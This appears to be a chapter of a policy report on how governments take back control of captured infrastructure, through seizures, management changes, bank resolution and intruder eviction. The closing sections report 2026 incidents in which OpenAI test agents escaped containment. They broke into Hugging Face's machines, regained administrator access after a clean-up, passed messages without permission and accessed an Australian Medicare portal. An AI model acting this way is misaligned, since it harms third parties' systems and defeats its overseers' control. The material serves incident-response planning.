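In the seizures that kept a business running, the workers accepted the new authority and already knew how to do their jobs, so the government did not have to find people who could drive trains or make shells. It supplied an official, a legal order and sometimes soldiers.

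Workers often had something to gain from a takeover. At S. A. Woods, the union expected the government to enforce a ruling in its favor, and the shell plant was in full production when the Army arrived. In Detroit, Montgomery Ward's strikers cheerfully ended a 19-day picket when the Army took over. Even strikers who had lost their case usually went back to work. After a dispute between rival unions closed leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, in 1943, the workers ignored a personal appeal from Roosevelt, but 82% of them reported for work two days after the War Department took possession.

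Managers were easier to replace, but replacing them sometimes hurt production. In 1941 the board of Air Associates dismissed the old management at the War Department's urging, and the company settled with its union. Within three months of getting its plant back, the company had fallen behind on production again, and it recovered only when the former managers regained control. They had handled the labor dispute badly, but they evidently knew more about making aircraft parts than their successors did.

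None of these cases shows what happens when skilled workers side with the owner against the state. Most wartime seizures settled labor disputes, so at least one side usually had a reason to cooperate. British Steel's workers had one too, because they stood to lose their jobs if Jingye closed the furnaces.

### Seizing the captured control center

Seizure is a natural response to the defiant owner in version A of the captured control center, because the government can put its own representative in the control room and promise to pay the staff. Protecting the staff from lawsuits, as in the British model, would remove one reason to stay loyal to the owner, and the threat of prison would give them another reason to change sides. If the staff on duty accept the government's authority, it could take control within hours of the order being signed.

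If the staff refuse, the government has to find people who can run that particular grid. The Army took more than a month to settle on a new operator for S. A. Woods, while willing workers kept making shells. A control center balances supply and demand continuously and cannot wait that long. Neighboring grid companies employ people with similar skills, but those people would not know the local lines and equipment, and the departing staff might have changed the passwords.

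The owner might also keep control from a distance, as Avery did by telephone. A representative who occupies the building but leaves the owner's remote access working repeats the mistake of April 1944. The Army's approach that December suggests also taking over the communications, the records, the authority to dismiss managers, and any other site from which someone could run the business.

In version C, the government would take over the building, the equipment and a staff who already supported it, but the automated agent would keep the credentials. Officials could not offer the agent wages or threaten it with jail.

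Seizure could still help if the operator hesitated, for example because it feared the cost of switching off its own systems or hiring outside engineers. The representative could make those decisions and spend the money. The British act requires anyone who has dealings with the company or its assets to assist, so a law modeled on it could also compel the center's software suppliers to help.

Taking over a business usually works because the state inherits employees who can run it. If software had been making most of a grid control center's decisions before the government's representative took over, the remaining employees might be willing to obey the representative but have little practice at balancing the grid without that software.

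## Replacing managers or owners

When a seizure ends, the old management may come back, as Sewell Avery did at Montgomery Ward in 1945. A government that wants a more lasting change can replace a company's managers, take away its shareholders' votes, move the business into another company or become the owner itself.

### What changes hands

Governments replace managers or owners through administration, nationalization, trusteeship and bank resolution. In a trusteeship, a trustee exercises the owners' voting rights and can use them to dismiss the directors. In bank resolution, a public authority takes over a failing bank and transfers its business to a healthy one.

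| | Management | Voting rights | Assets | Title to the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Moves to the administrator | Stay with the shareholders, but have little effect | Stay in the company until the administrator sells them | Stays with the shareholders |
| Trusteeship | Stays, unless the trustee dismisses the managers | Move to the trustee | Stay in the company | Stays with the shareholders |
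| US bank resolution | Moves to the receiver | Move to the receiver | Move to the receiver, then to a buyer or a temporary bank | Stays with the shareholders, who are paid last |
| Nationalization | Stays, unless the state changes it | Move to the state | Stay in the company | Moves to the state |

Nationalization is the largest legal change of the four, but it may make the least difference to a company's daily operations. Legal ownership mostly determines who bears the losses and who profits from a later sale. A government that urgently needs different decisions must control the managers or have the votes to replace them. At British Steel, for example, ministers were already directing the plant before the state became its owner.

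### Closing a bank over a weekend

American bank regulators have more practice at replacing a company's management quickly than almost any other officials. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, has handled failed banks since 1933. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes the usual steps:

1. The authority that licensed the bank warns the FDIC that it may fail. FDIC staff visit the bank and collect details of its deposits, loans, contracts and computer systems.
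2. The FDIC secretly offers the bank to healthy competitors. They study its records in an online data room and submit sealed bids, ideally a week or two before the closing. The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least.
3. The licensing authority closes the bank, traditionally on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes custody of the premises, records and assets, and acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, officers and directors.
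4. Over the weekend, FDIC staff work with the bank's employees to bring its accounts up to date. On Monday the branches reopen under the buyer's control. If there is no buyer, the FDIC can run a temporary "bridge bank".

The process generally takes 90 days or less when a bank is running out of capital, but there is much less time when it is running out of cash.

The FDIC had one day to prepare to take over Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and had $209 billion in assets. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the FDIC had put the bank on a watch list in April 2022, but did not learn that it might fail until Thursday, March 9, 2023, as customers rushed to withdraw their money. The next day, California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

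The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new temporary bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, allowed that bank to start operating as soon as the FDIC received the approval letter (OCC, 2023). The FDIC (2023) promised insured customers access to their money by Monday morning.

Most of the money was above the insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. On Sunday, the Treasury secretary invoked an exception for threats to the whole financial system, which freed the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest option. On Monday, March 13, a bridge bank holding all the deposits and nearly all the assets opened with normal hours and online banking, as S&P Global (2023) reported. First Citizens Bank agreed to buy the bridge bank's deposits and loans on March 26.

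Little of this speed came from planning for Silicon Valley Bank in particular. The bank had filed a resolution plan a few months earlier, but the FDIC had not finished reviewing it, according to the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions*. The FDIC relied on general preparations that would have worked for many banks:

- The law let it transfer deposits and assets without the consent of a court, another agency or the bank's contract partners. Courts can rarely review its decisions as receiver, so it did not face the kind of injunction that threatened Truman's seizure of the steel mills.
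- It had standard documents for setting up a bridge bank.
- It had an insurance fund to absorb the loss, which PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why* puts at an estimated $16.1 billion.
- The failed bank's own staff and computer systems kept working.

The missing preparation delayed the sale. The FDIC's vice chairman, Travis Hill, said the bank could not fill a data room for bidders, and Nicodemus (2023) reports that quick access to good financial data and lists of key employees was lacking. First Republic Bank, which failed seven weeks later, stayed open long enough for the FDIC to market it for four days. JPMorgan Chase bought it on the day it closed, and the FDIC did not need a bridge bank.

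Under a proposal described in Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, large banks would no longer have to write a full strategy for their own failure, because the FDIC would have to repeat such hypothetical analysis anyway. The experience of 2023, when an unread plan helped nobody, gives this argument some support. It also suggests that the FDIC should keep requiring usable data and staff lists.

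The inspector general also found a weakness that matters more for a captured hub. Before the failures, FDIC staff had concluded that their process for securing a failed bank's computer systems would not scale up to a large bank. In 2023 the agency got around some of its technical shortcomings by using the failed banks' own systems and staff. That was reasonable because these banks had run out of cash and nobody had broken into them. If an intruder had controlled a bank's payments system, the FDIC would have reopened the bank on Monday with the intruder still in that system.

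### Energy companies in Britain and Germany

Soaring gas prices and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Britain and Germany to replace the managers or owners of three large energy companies. Bulb was a British household supplier with more than 1.5 million customers. Gazprom Germania was the German arm of Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, and Uniper was Germany's largest gas importer.

| | Bulb | Gazprom Germania | Uniper |
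|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Special administration, November 24, 2021 | Trusteeship, April 4, 2022, then nationalization in November | Nationalization, completed in December 2022 |
| Statute | Energy Act 2011 | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, later the Energy Security Act | Energy Security Act |
| Time taken | Two days after Bulb announced that it would enter administration | Four days after Gazprom gave up the company | Three months after the government agreed to nationalize it |
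| Public money | About £3 billion in support, since repaid | €6.3 billion in new capital, plus state-backed loans | €13.5 billion in new capital |
| What kept supply going | Government funding to buy energy, and networks that Bulb did not run | The existing staff, and loans to buy replacement gas | The existing staff, and loans to buy replacement gas |

When a small British energy supplier fails, the regulator normally transfers its customers to a competitor. Bulb was too big for that, so a court appointed special administrators, whose first duty was to keep supplying customers, whereas an ordinary administrator works mainly for creditors. The appointment was quick, but Bulb stayed in administration for almost 13 months, until another supplier, Octopus, took over its customers. In November 2022 official forecasters expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion. Energy prices then fell, and Octopus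 finished repaying the government's support in 2024.

Bulb bought energy and sent out bills, while other companies ran the power plants, pipes and cables, so its customers would have had electricity the next morning even if its offices had been empty. The case shows that a court can replace a company's management within days, but it provides little evidence about replacing the people who run physical equipment.

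Gazprom Germania owned important infrastructure, including Germany's largest gas storage site. On March 31, 2022, Gazprom gave up the company, and its obscure new Russian owner ordered it to liquidate. The German economy ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, the company's trustee. The agency received the shareholders' voting rights and the power to instruct and dismiss managers. This was enough to stop the liquidation, and the German employees stayed at work.

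In May, Russia imposed sanctions on most of the group, and the Russian gas it had relied on stopped arriving. The trusteeship gave Germany control of the company in Berlin but not of its Russian supplier. Germany could replace the lost gas only by lending the company money to buy it elsewhere at very high prices.

Uniper's managers were cooperating with the German government, and the company's problem was the cost of replacing the gas that Russia no longer delivered. The government agreed to take a 30% stake in July 2022. In September it agreed to take almost all of the company and to pay the Finnish parent, Fortum, about €500 million for its shares. Uniper kept buying gas with state-backed credit while shareholders and the European Commission considered the deal. The government could take three months over the change of ownership because nobody was misusing Uniper's pipelines or storage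 sites.

A government may hesitate to put a failing utility into administration if it might have to fund the company during the process, which gave the British government a strong reason to wait in the case of Thames Water. The company supplies water or sewerage services to about 16 million people in and around London, and had more than £16 billion of debt. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a court can put a water company into special administration if it is insolvent or has seriously breached its main duties. In 2025 Thames Water's creditors provided an emergency loan, the American investment firm KKR dropped a plan to invest, and the government hired advisers to prepare for special administration. The company was still negotiating with its creditors and the regulator at the end of that year.

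### Nexperia and its Chinese factories

In all of the energy cases, the people who ran the company's equipment accepted the new authority. At Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, many of them recently did not. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test the chips. The head of its Chinese unit says the plant in Dongguan, southern China, handled about 70% of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

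On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order concerning Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), Karremans justified the order by saying that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and production equipment to a foreign company Zhang controlled, and planned to close or shrink European sites. The order required Nexperia to get the ministry's permission for one year before relocating parts of the company or dismissing executives. Karremans insisted that this was supervision and that the state had not taken control.

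The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the act does not explain the powers the minister cited or set criteria for using them, which appears to leave the minister considerable discretion. Such vague wording lets a minister act quickly, but it also gives a foreign owner grounds to call the action arbitrary.

A court replaced Nexperia's management in separate proceedings. On October 1, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies. On October 7, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* emphasizes that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, but the subsidiary has lost its majority of the votes. The staff in Europe accepted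 the new leadership.

On October 4, before the court had ruled, China's commerce ministry responded by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. The resulting shortages stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers.

On October 18, Nexperia's Chinese unit published a statement telling employees to keep following local management, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025). The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* reported that employees had "the right to refuse" any outside instruction that the unit's legal representative had not approved, even one sent through company email. The unit also said it was still paying salaries as usual, so employees could obey it without losing pay.

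Nexperia headquarters' *Update on company developments*, published on November 14, 2025, described how the local managers had made themselves independent. They had kept the Chinese companies' official seals, which authenticate contracts and other documents in China, opened new bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. Headquarters called all this unauthorized, but the managers had a workforce, a factory, a way to sign documents and a source of income, which were the main things they needed to run a business.

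Headquarters still had the wafers, and in late October it stopped supplying them directly to the Dongguan plant, saying the Chinese unit refused to pay. The Chinese unit called this a fabrication and said headquarters owed the plant 1 billion yuan (归泷, 2025, *安世中国:已建立充足的成品与在制品库存*). Both sides thought the plant had enough stock for some time. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers before the end of 2025, and by September 2026 the plant was running again. The cutoff hurt the unit, but it also gave local managers time and a strong reason to stop depending on Europe.

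The Dutch government backed down first, when Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 2025. China had already begun to allow exports again, and Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. Two weeks earlier, China's commerce ministry had said the Dutch side was fully responsible for the disruption, according to Global Times' *China slams Dutch side for not fixing Nexperia issue* (2025). The ministry welcomed the suspension but said it did not address the root cause.

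Suspending the order did not affect the court's measures. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It also acknowledged that a rift had opened between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company after its October ruling.

Wingtech then sued in Dongguan, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control. In August the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw part of its claim and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) sets out the rival positions after that ruling:

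- The officials appointed by the Dutch court say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. They believe that returning control of the whole company to Wingtech would endanger it, because of export controls in several countries. They are looking for investors but say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake.
- Wingtech accuses the officials of trying to expropriate it and of discriminating against Chinese investors. It says that the ruling has no legal effect in China, although it could face up to €300 million in penalties for disobeying.

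The two sides disagree about who broke the company apart, but the Chinese unit's own statement leaves little doubt that it refused to follow headquarters. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its results, effective October 1, 2025, and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

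A parent company controls a foreign factory through local managers, and it may need local courts and officials to remove managers who refuse to leave. The Dutch court could decide who voted the shares in Nijmegen, but it could not send officers to enforce its decision in Dongguan. Dutch penalties can still hurt Wingtech if it has money or property that Dutch courts can reach, but after more than a year they have not restored Nexperia's control of its Chinese factories.

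### New management for the captured control center

In version A of the captured control center, where the owner defies the state, replacing the management is a promising option. A trustee with the owner's votes could dismiss the directors and appoint new ones, and the staff would keep the same employer. But the government would need a law that allows this when an owner defies it. British energy administration is meant mainly for companies that cannot pay their debts, and a defiant owner may have plenty of money. American banking law is a better model because the FDIC can close even a solvent insured bank if it conceals its records or willfully violates an order to stop a practice. Few countries have an equivalent for electricity grids.

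Nexperia's experience would matter if the owner were foreign or ran some of the center's systems from abroad. The new board could order an overseas office to give up its remote access, but the people there might obey the old owner instead, as the staff in Dongguan did. The board would then have to block that access from its own side.

In version C, an automated agent holds the credentials, and the existing managers already want to remove it. New managers would have the same powers and the same problem. They could hire engineers, spend money, sign contracts and dismiss employees, but the center's equipment would still accept the agent's commands. The credentials resemble the seals that Nexperia's Chinese managers kept, because whoever has them can act in the company's name. Nexperia could warn its customers about the unauthorized accounts, but a warning has no effect on a high-voltage switch,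 which will keep carrying out valid commands until someone changes its settings or disconnects it.

Creating a "bridge operator", as regulators created a bridge bank for Silicon Valley Bank, would not solve this problem either. A government could set one up over a weekend and transfer the center's license, contracts and employees to it. The bridge bank worked because depositors only needed a new bank that owed them their money and could pay it. A new grid operator would have to use the same switches and control software as the old one, and the agent would still have access to them.

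Like a seizure, a change of management could help if the old managers were delaying a solution. The company's software and cloud suppliers would also recognize the new managers as representing their customer, which could help the company recover accounts the agent had taken over. Engineers would still have to revoke the stolen credentials, and they could start before the old board was replaced.

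## Removing an intruder from a working system

An order, a seizure or a new board changes who may lawfully give instructions at a hub. Eviction, by contrast, is the technical removal of an intruder from systems that keep running. It can deal with stolen credentials directly because it changes which instructions the equipment will accept.

The operator's own engineers usually remove the intruder, often with help from a security firm. They need no emergency power, because the systems belong to their employer. The law matters when the operator refuses to act or lacks the skill, or when the intruder is working through equipment that belongs to thousands of other people.

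### The order of work

The standard American guide to responding to computer incidents, as Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, summarizes it, runs from preparation and detection through containment, eradication and recovery. For a control center that has to keep running, the eviction itself would go roughly as follows:

1. Find every foothold. Investigators look for each account, device and program that gives the intruder a way in, including any that the intruder is not using yet.
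2. Prepare. Engineers get new credentials and clean equipment ready, and discuss the plan somewhere the intruder cannot read it.
3. Revoke access at once. Within a few hours, engineers cancel the stolen credentials, block the intruder's connections and isolate the compromised machines.
4. Rebuild. Engineers reinstall those machines from copies they trust, and close the gap that let the intruder in.
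5. Verify. Staff watch for signs of a return, often for months, and outside specialists may check their work.

The third step has to be sudden because intruders usually keep several ways in. If engineers close only the first one they find, the intruder loses little and learns that somebody is looking. The intruder can then switch to an undiscovered route, create new accounts, erase the records that investigators need, or do damage while there is still time. American officials had this problem in late 2014 when they tried to remove Russian hackers from the State Department's unclassified email system. Each time the defenders cut the intruders' connection, the intruders set up another. Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, later called it "hand-to-hand combat".

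Preparing properly takes time, though, and the intruder keeps access until it is done. That may be tolerable when a spy is copying email, but if an intruder at a control center is already switching off power lines, the operator has to cut the outside connections immediately, even if that warns the intruder and leaves staff running the grid by hand.

Cutting the connections only contains the intruder. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started. He is writing about catastrophic loss of control over AI systems, which might leave dormant copies of themselves on scattered devices, but the argument applies equally to a hacker who can get back in through a forgotten account.

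### Australia's power to step in

In 2021, Australia's Parliament added Part 3A to the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) to cover operators that cannot or will not evict an intruder.

The minister for home affairs can activate Part 3A when a cyber incident is affecting a critical infrastructure asset, or is about to. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's defense, its national security, or its social or economic stability. The minister must also find that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The minister may then authorize the secretary of the department, its most senior official, to use one of three powers:

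- An information order, which the Act calls an information gathering direction, makes a company hand over facts that help officials decide whether they need a stronger power.
- An action direction tells a company to do something, or to refrain from doing it. The minister must first find that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. Disobedience can bring up to two years in prison.
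- An intervention request asks the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defense agency, to do the work. ASD staff may then enter the company's systems, alter or delete data, install software and disconnect machines.

The minister can authorize an intervention only if an action direction would not be a practical and effective response. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree. According to *Government Assistance*, a summary from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, the government will use these powers only as a last resort.

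Three ministers can agree within an hour if they are all available and persuaded, and the home affairs minister may give the authorization orally. The authorization lasts for up to 20 days, after which the minister can issue another. Under the Act, the minister must consult the company before an action direction or an intervention, unless the delay would defeat its purpose.

Outside review comes later and is fairly weak. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the secretary must report in writing to a parliamentary committee on any incident in which officials use the powers, and that companies cannot challenge a decision under Australia's main statute on judicial review. Companies can still ask a court to decide whether the minister acted outside the law, but ASD would probably have finished by the time they did.

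A 2024 amendment extended the information orders and action directions to the consequences of other incidents, such as natural disasters (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). ASD can still intervene only in cyber incidents.

ASD is not publicly known to have intervened under Part 3A, so there is no public record of how quickly or successfully it can use the power. The power's existence may still make companies more willing to accept informal help from ASD.

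Part 3A avoids one weakness of seizure because the state brings its own specialists instead of relying on the operator's staff. But those specialists know more about intruders than about any particular electricity grid. They would need the operator's engineers to tell them which machines they could safely disconnect, and an operator that had refused to act might also refuse to explain its equipment.

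Part 3A best fits version B of the captured control center, where human intruders hold the credentials and the operator may be unable to remove them. It fits version A poorly because the Act treats access to a computer as unauthorized when the person who causes it is not entitled to do so, and an owner is normally entitled to use its own systems. "Unwilling" therefore mainly describes an operator that neglects an intruder, and does not obviously cover a defiant owner.

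The same wording causes some doubt in version C, because an automated agent is not a person. A minister could argue that the person who built or launched the agent caused the access, even without intending it. That argument would probably be good enough during an emergency, but it would be harder to make if nobody knew where the agent had come from.

### American clean-ups by court order

The United States has no equivalent of Part 3A, but its courts have let the government remove malicious software from private computers without first asking the owners. Unlike emergency orders under the Defense Production Act or the Federal Power Act, these court orders require nothing of the owner and allow government agents to act on the machine directly.

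The main obstacle used to be that a judge could generally authorize searches only within one district. In December 2016, a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let a single judge issue a warrant covering hacked computers in five or more districts.

The three best-known operations dealt with very different numbers of machines:

| | Coreflood, 2011 | Exchange servers, 2021 | Volt Typhoon routers, 2023–24 |
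|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A network that had infected more than 2 million computers | Hundreds of email servers in the United States | Hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States |
| Time since the intrusion began | Nearly ten years | About three months | Nearly two years for the router network |
| What the government did | Took over the command servers and told the malicious program to stop | Deleted one hacking group's remaining backdoors | Deleted the malicious program and blocked its connections |
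| What remained | The program itself, on most of the computers | The original security flaw, and any other malicious software | Old, vulnerable routers, and intruders inside other networks |

Coreflood was a program that criminals used to steal banking passwords. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut, and a federal judge allowed the government to replace their five command servers with its own. The new server sent each infected computer in the United States a command to stop running the program. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep resending the command. In a little over a week, daily requests from infected American computers fell from almost 800,000 to fewer than 100,000. The FBI deleted the program only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing, about 19,000 in all.

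In April 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' backdoors from Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the servers' owners. Chinese state-backed hackers had begun breaking into companies' servers that January, and other groups joined in after Microsoft disclosed the flaws on March 2. Most owners cleaned up their own servers, but hundreds did not. On April 9 a judge in Texas approved a warrant, and four days later the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed one early group's backdoors. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards, but it had not repaired the flaws or looked for anything else the hackers had left, so an owner who ignored the message could be hacked again.

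Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-backed group that, according to American agencies, has been preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. It hid its activity by sending it through other people's old routers. In December 2023 the FBI used warrants to delete the group's software from hundreds of these routers, and the Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024. The protection was temporary, because restarting a router would undo some of it and the manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates for most of the models. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network on similar equipment.

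The router operation also did not remove Volt Typhoon's other footholds. A week after the Justice Department's announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. One victim was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security firm Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days before it removed them.

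Judges caused little of the delay in these cases. The warrant for the Exchange servers took effect within days, whereas investigators needed weeks or years to understand the intrusions. The government also had to make sure its own commands would not damage the machines. The FBI was able to test its method on the relevant router models beforehand because they were ordinary retail products. Such testing is harder for a grid control center, which has a unique combination of equipment, and an error there could cause the blackout that the operation was meant to prevent.

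In versions B and C the operator would consent to a clean-up of its own systems, so the government would not need a warrant. Court orders would be more useful for cleaning other people's computers that the intruder was using to reach the center. This could interrupt the attack, though an intruder with working credentials would only need to find another route.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

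A separate Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, got into the networks of the largest American telephone companies, which had far more money and expertise than the owners of old routers. The break-ins became public in autumn 2024, and by late December the White House had counted nine affected American companies. The intruders had collected records of who called whom and listened to some calls of people in government and politics. They also reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

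Estimates of how long the group had been inside vary because investigators measure different things. The FBI has traced the wider campaign back to at least 2019. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, reported in February 2025 that the intruders had kept access to one network for more than three years. By either measure, the intruders went undetected for far longer than the companies have spent trying to remove them.

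It is unclear whether the intruders are out of the networks. In December 2024 a senior CISA official said the agency could not be certain that the companies had evicted them, or predict when they would do so. At the end of that month AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were secure. But in July 2025 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said the group was "largely contained", dormant in the networks and confined to the places it had already reached. In February 2026 another FBI official said the threat from the group continued.

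A dormant intruder has been contained but not removed, so Leatherman's description is hard to reconcile with what AT&T and Verizon had said. The two accounts might concern different companies, or they might reflect different standards, since a company can honestly report that it sees no activity while an intruder is dormant. Outsiders can't determine whether either explanation is right. Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for the security assessments behind their assurances, and said in February 2026 that the companies had blocked the release of those assessments.

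An information order like Australia's could oblige a company to hand over such an assessment, but could not ensure that it was correct. Telephone networks contain equipment from several decades, much of it not designed to keep good records of who logs in, and replacing all of it would take years. A company that cannot afford to rebuild may have to settle for watching the intruder, which is risky if the intruder might later want to cause an outage instead of listening to calls.

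### Hugging Face and OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face evicted OpenAI's escaped test agents in July 2026 before either company knew whose they were. The agents had accessed parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's account. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort serious signals from routine ones, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the gap the agents had used to enter, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. They then began replacing many others as a precaution. A human intruder would have required much the same work, and staff could do all of it without knowing who or what the intruder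 was.

The main difference was the amount of activity to examine. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, and used AI to do in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. A grid operator that planned to rely on a commercial model in an emergency could have the same problem, and would do better to check beforehand.

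Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the old alert system had probably slowed the company's response.

Tracing the agents to OpenAI took longer than stopping them. Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16 and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate one of the company's own tests. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already canceled two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection by comparing records, four days after the disclosure and a week after the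 intrusion had ended.

Until then, Hugging Face had only shut the agents out of its own systems. Other agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on July 19 they were gaining wider access there. Perez says this is a general problem with automated agents, since stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. If an agent attacked a control center, an operator that had evicted it would still want to know where it was running, because it might come back.

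### A clean-up that did not last

Two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI tried to remove agents from one of its own servers and only partly succeeded. The agents had taken control of the server on June 26. An alert led responders to the activity the next day, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed under the load on July 4. On July 5 OpenAI took it offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the public internet again, and over the next two days other agents found a new way around the company's controls.

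OpenAI had repaired a server but was still running the same kind of agents on the same kind of task. Some had been trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages without permission, and they soon found another way to do so. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of those messages. On July 19, a different model's agents recovered material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server because they could create new credentials at any time.

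Human intruders come back after a partial removal because they know they have been noticed and still want something. OpenAI's agents could return without knowing they had been noticed, because any new agent with the same task and abilities might find a way in, especially if an earlier one had left notes. A search for footholds therefore has to include anything the agents wrote down, as well as the accounts and programs they used.

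The second clean-up was much more thorough. On July 20 OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, started rebuilding the affected systems, and blocked the test from running. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, although it found one more version running on July 29. A control center's operator could take most of these steps, but could not shut down a model that somebody else was running.

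Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were mostly missing in incidents involving agents, while the legal authority was missing in many other kinds. The classification is only as reliable as the incident reports, which may omit stops that took place. Still, the result fits the events of July, when Hugging Face needed skilled engineers and good records more than anyone's permission.

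### The Medicare portal

The other incident of 2026 went unnoticed by the organization it happened to. In the early hours of June 19, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to Parliament:

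- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- On September 10, four weeks later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.
- On September 11, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff found it during a daily check.
- On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
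- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23 about the breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that officials had first heard of the breach almost three months after it happened. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of the response.

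Whether the agent broke in at all is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code may have sent visitors to the data without asking them to log in. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had published the agent's activity records, which would help settle the question. The same article describes evidence that OpenAI's agents used real attack methods against other websites in May and June, so the doubts about this portal do not clear the agents in general.

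By September there was no intruder to remove. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access. Services Australia still had to find and fix the weakness, and the portal was offline on September 25. If the agent had kept its access and set out to do harm, it would have had 12 weeks before anyone at Services Australia read the warning.

Part 3A would not have shortened those weeks, because its orders go to companies that own, run or service infrastructure, and from August until September 10 the people who knew about the breach worked for an American AI developer. The government has since reviewed its own performance in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which also covers reporting obligations and information sharing between agencies. The government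 now plans a dedicated AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

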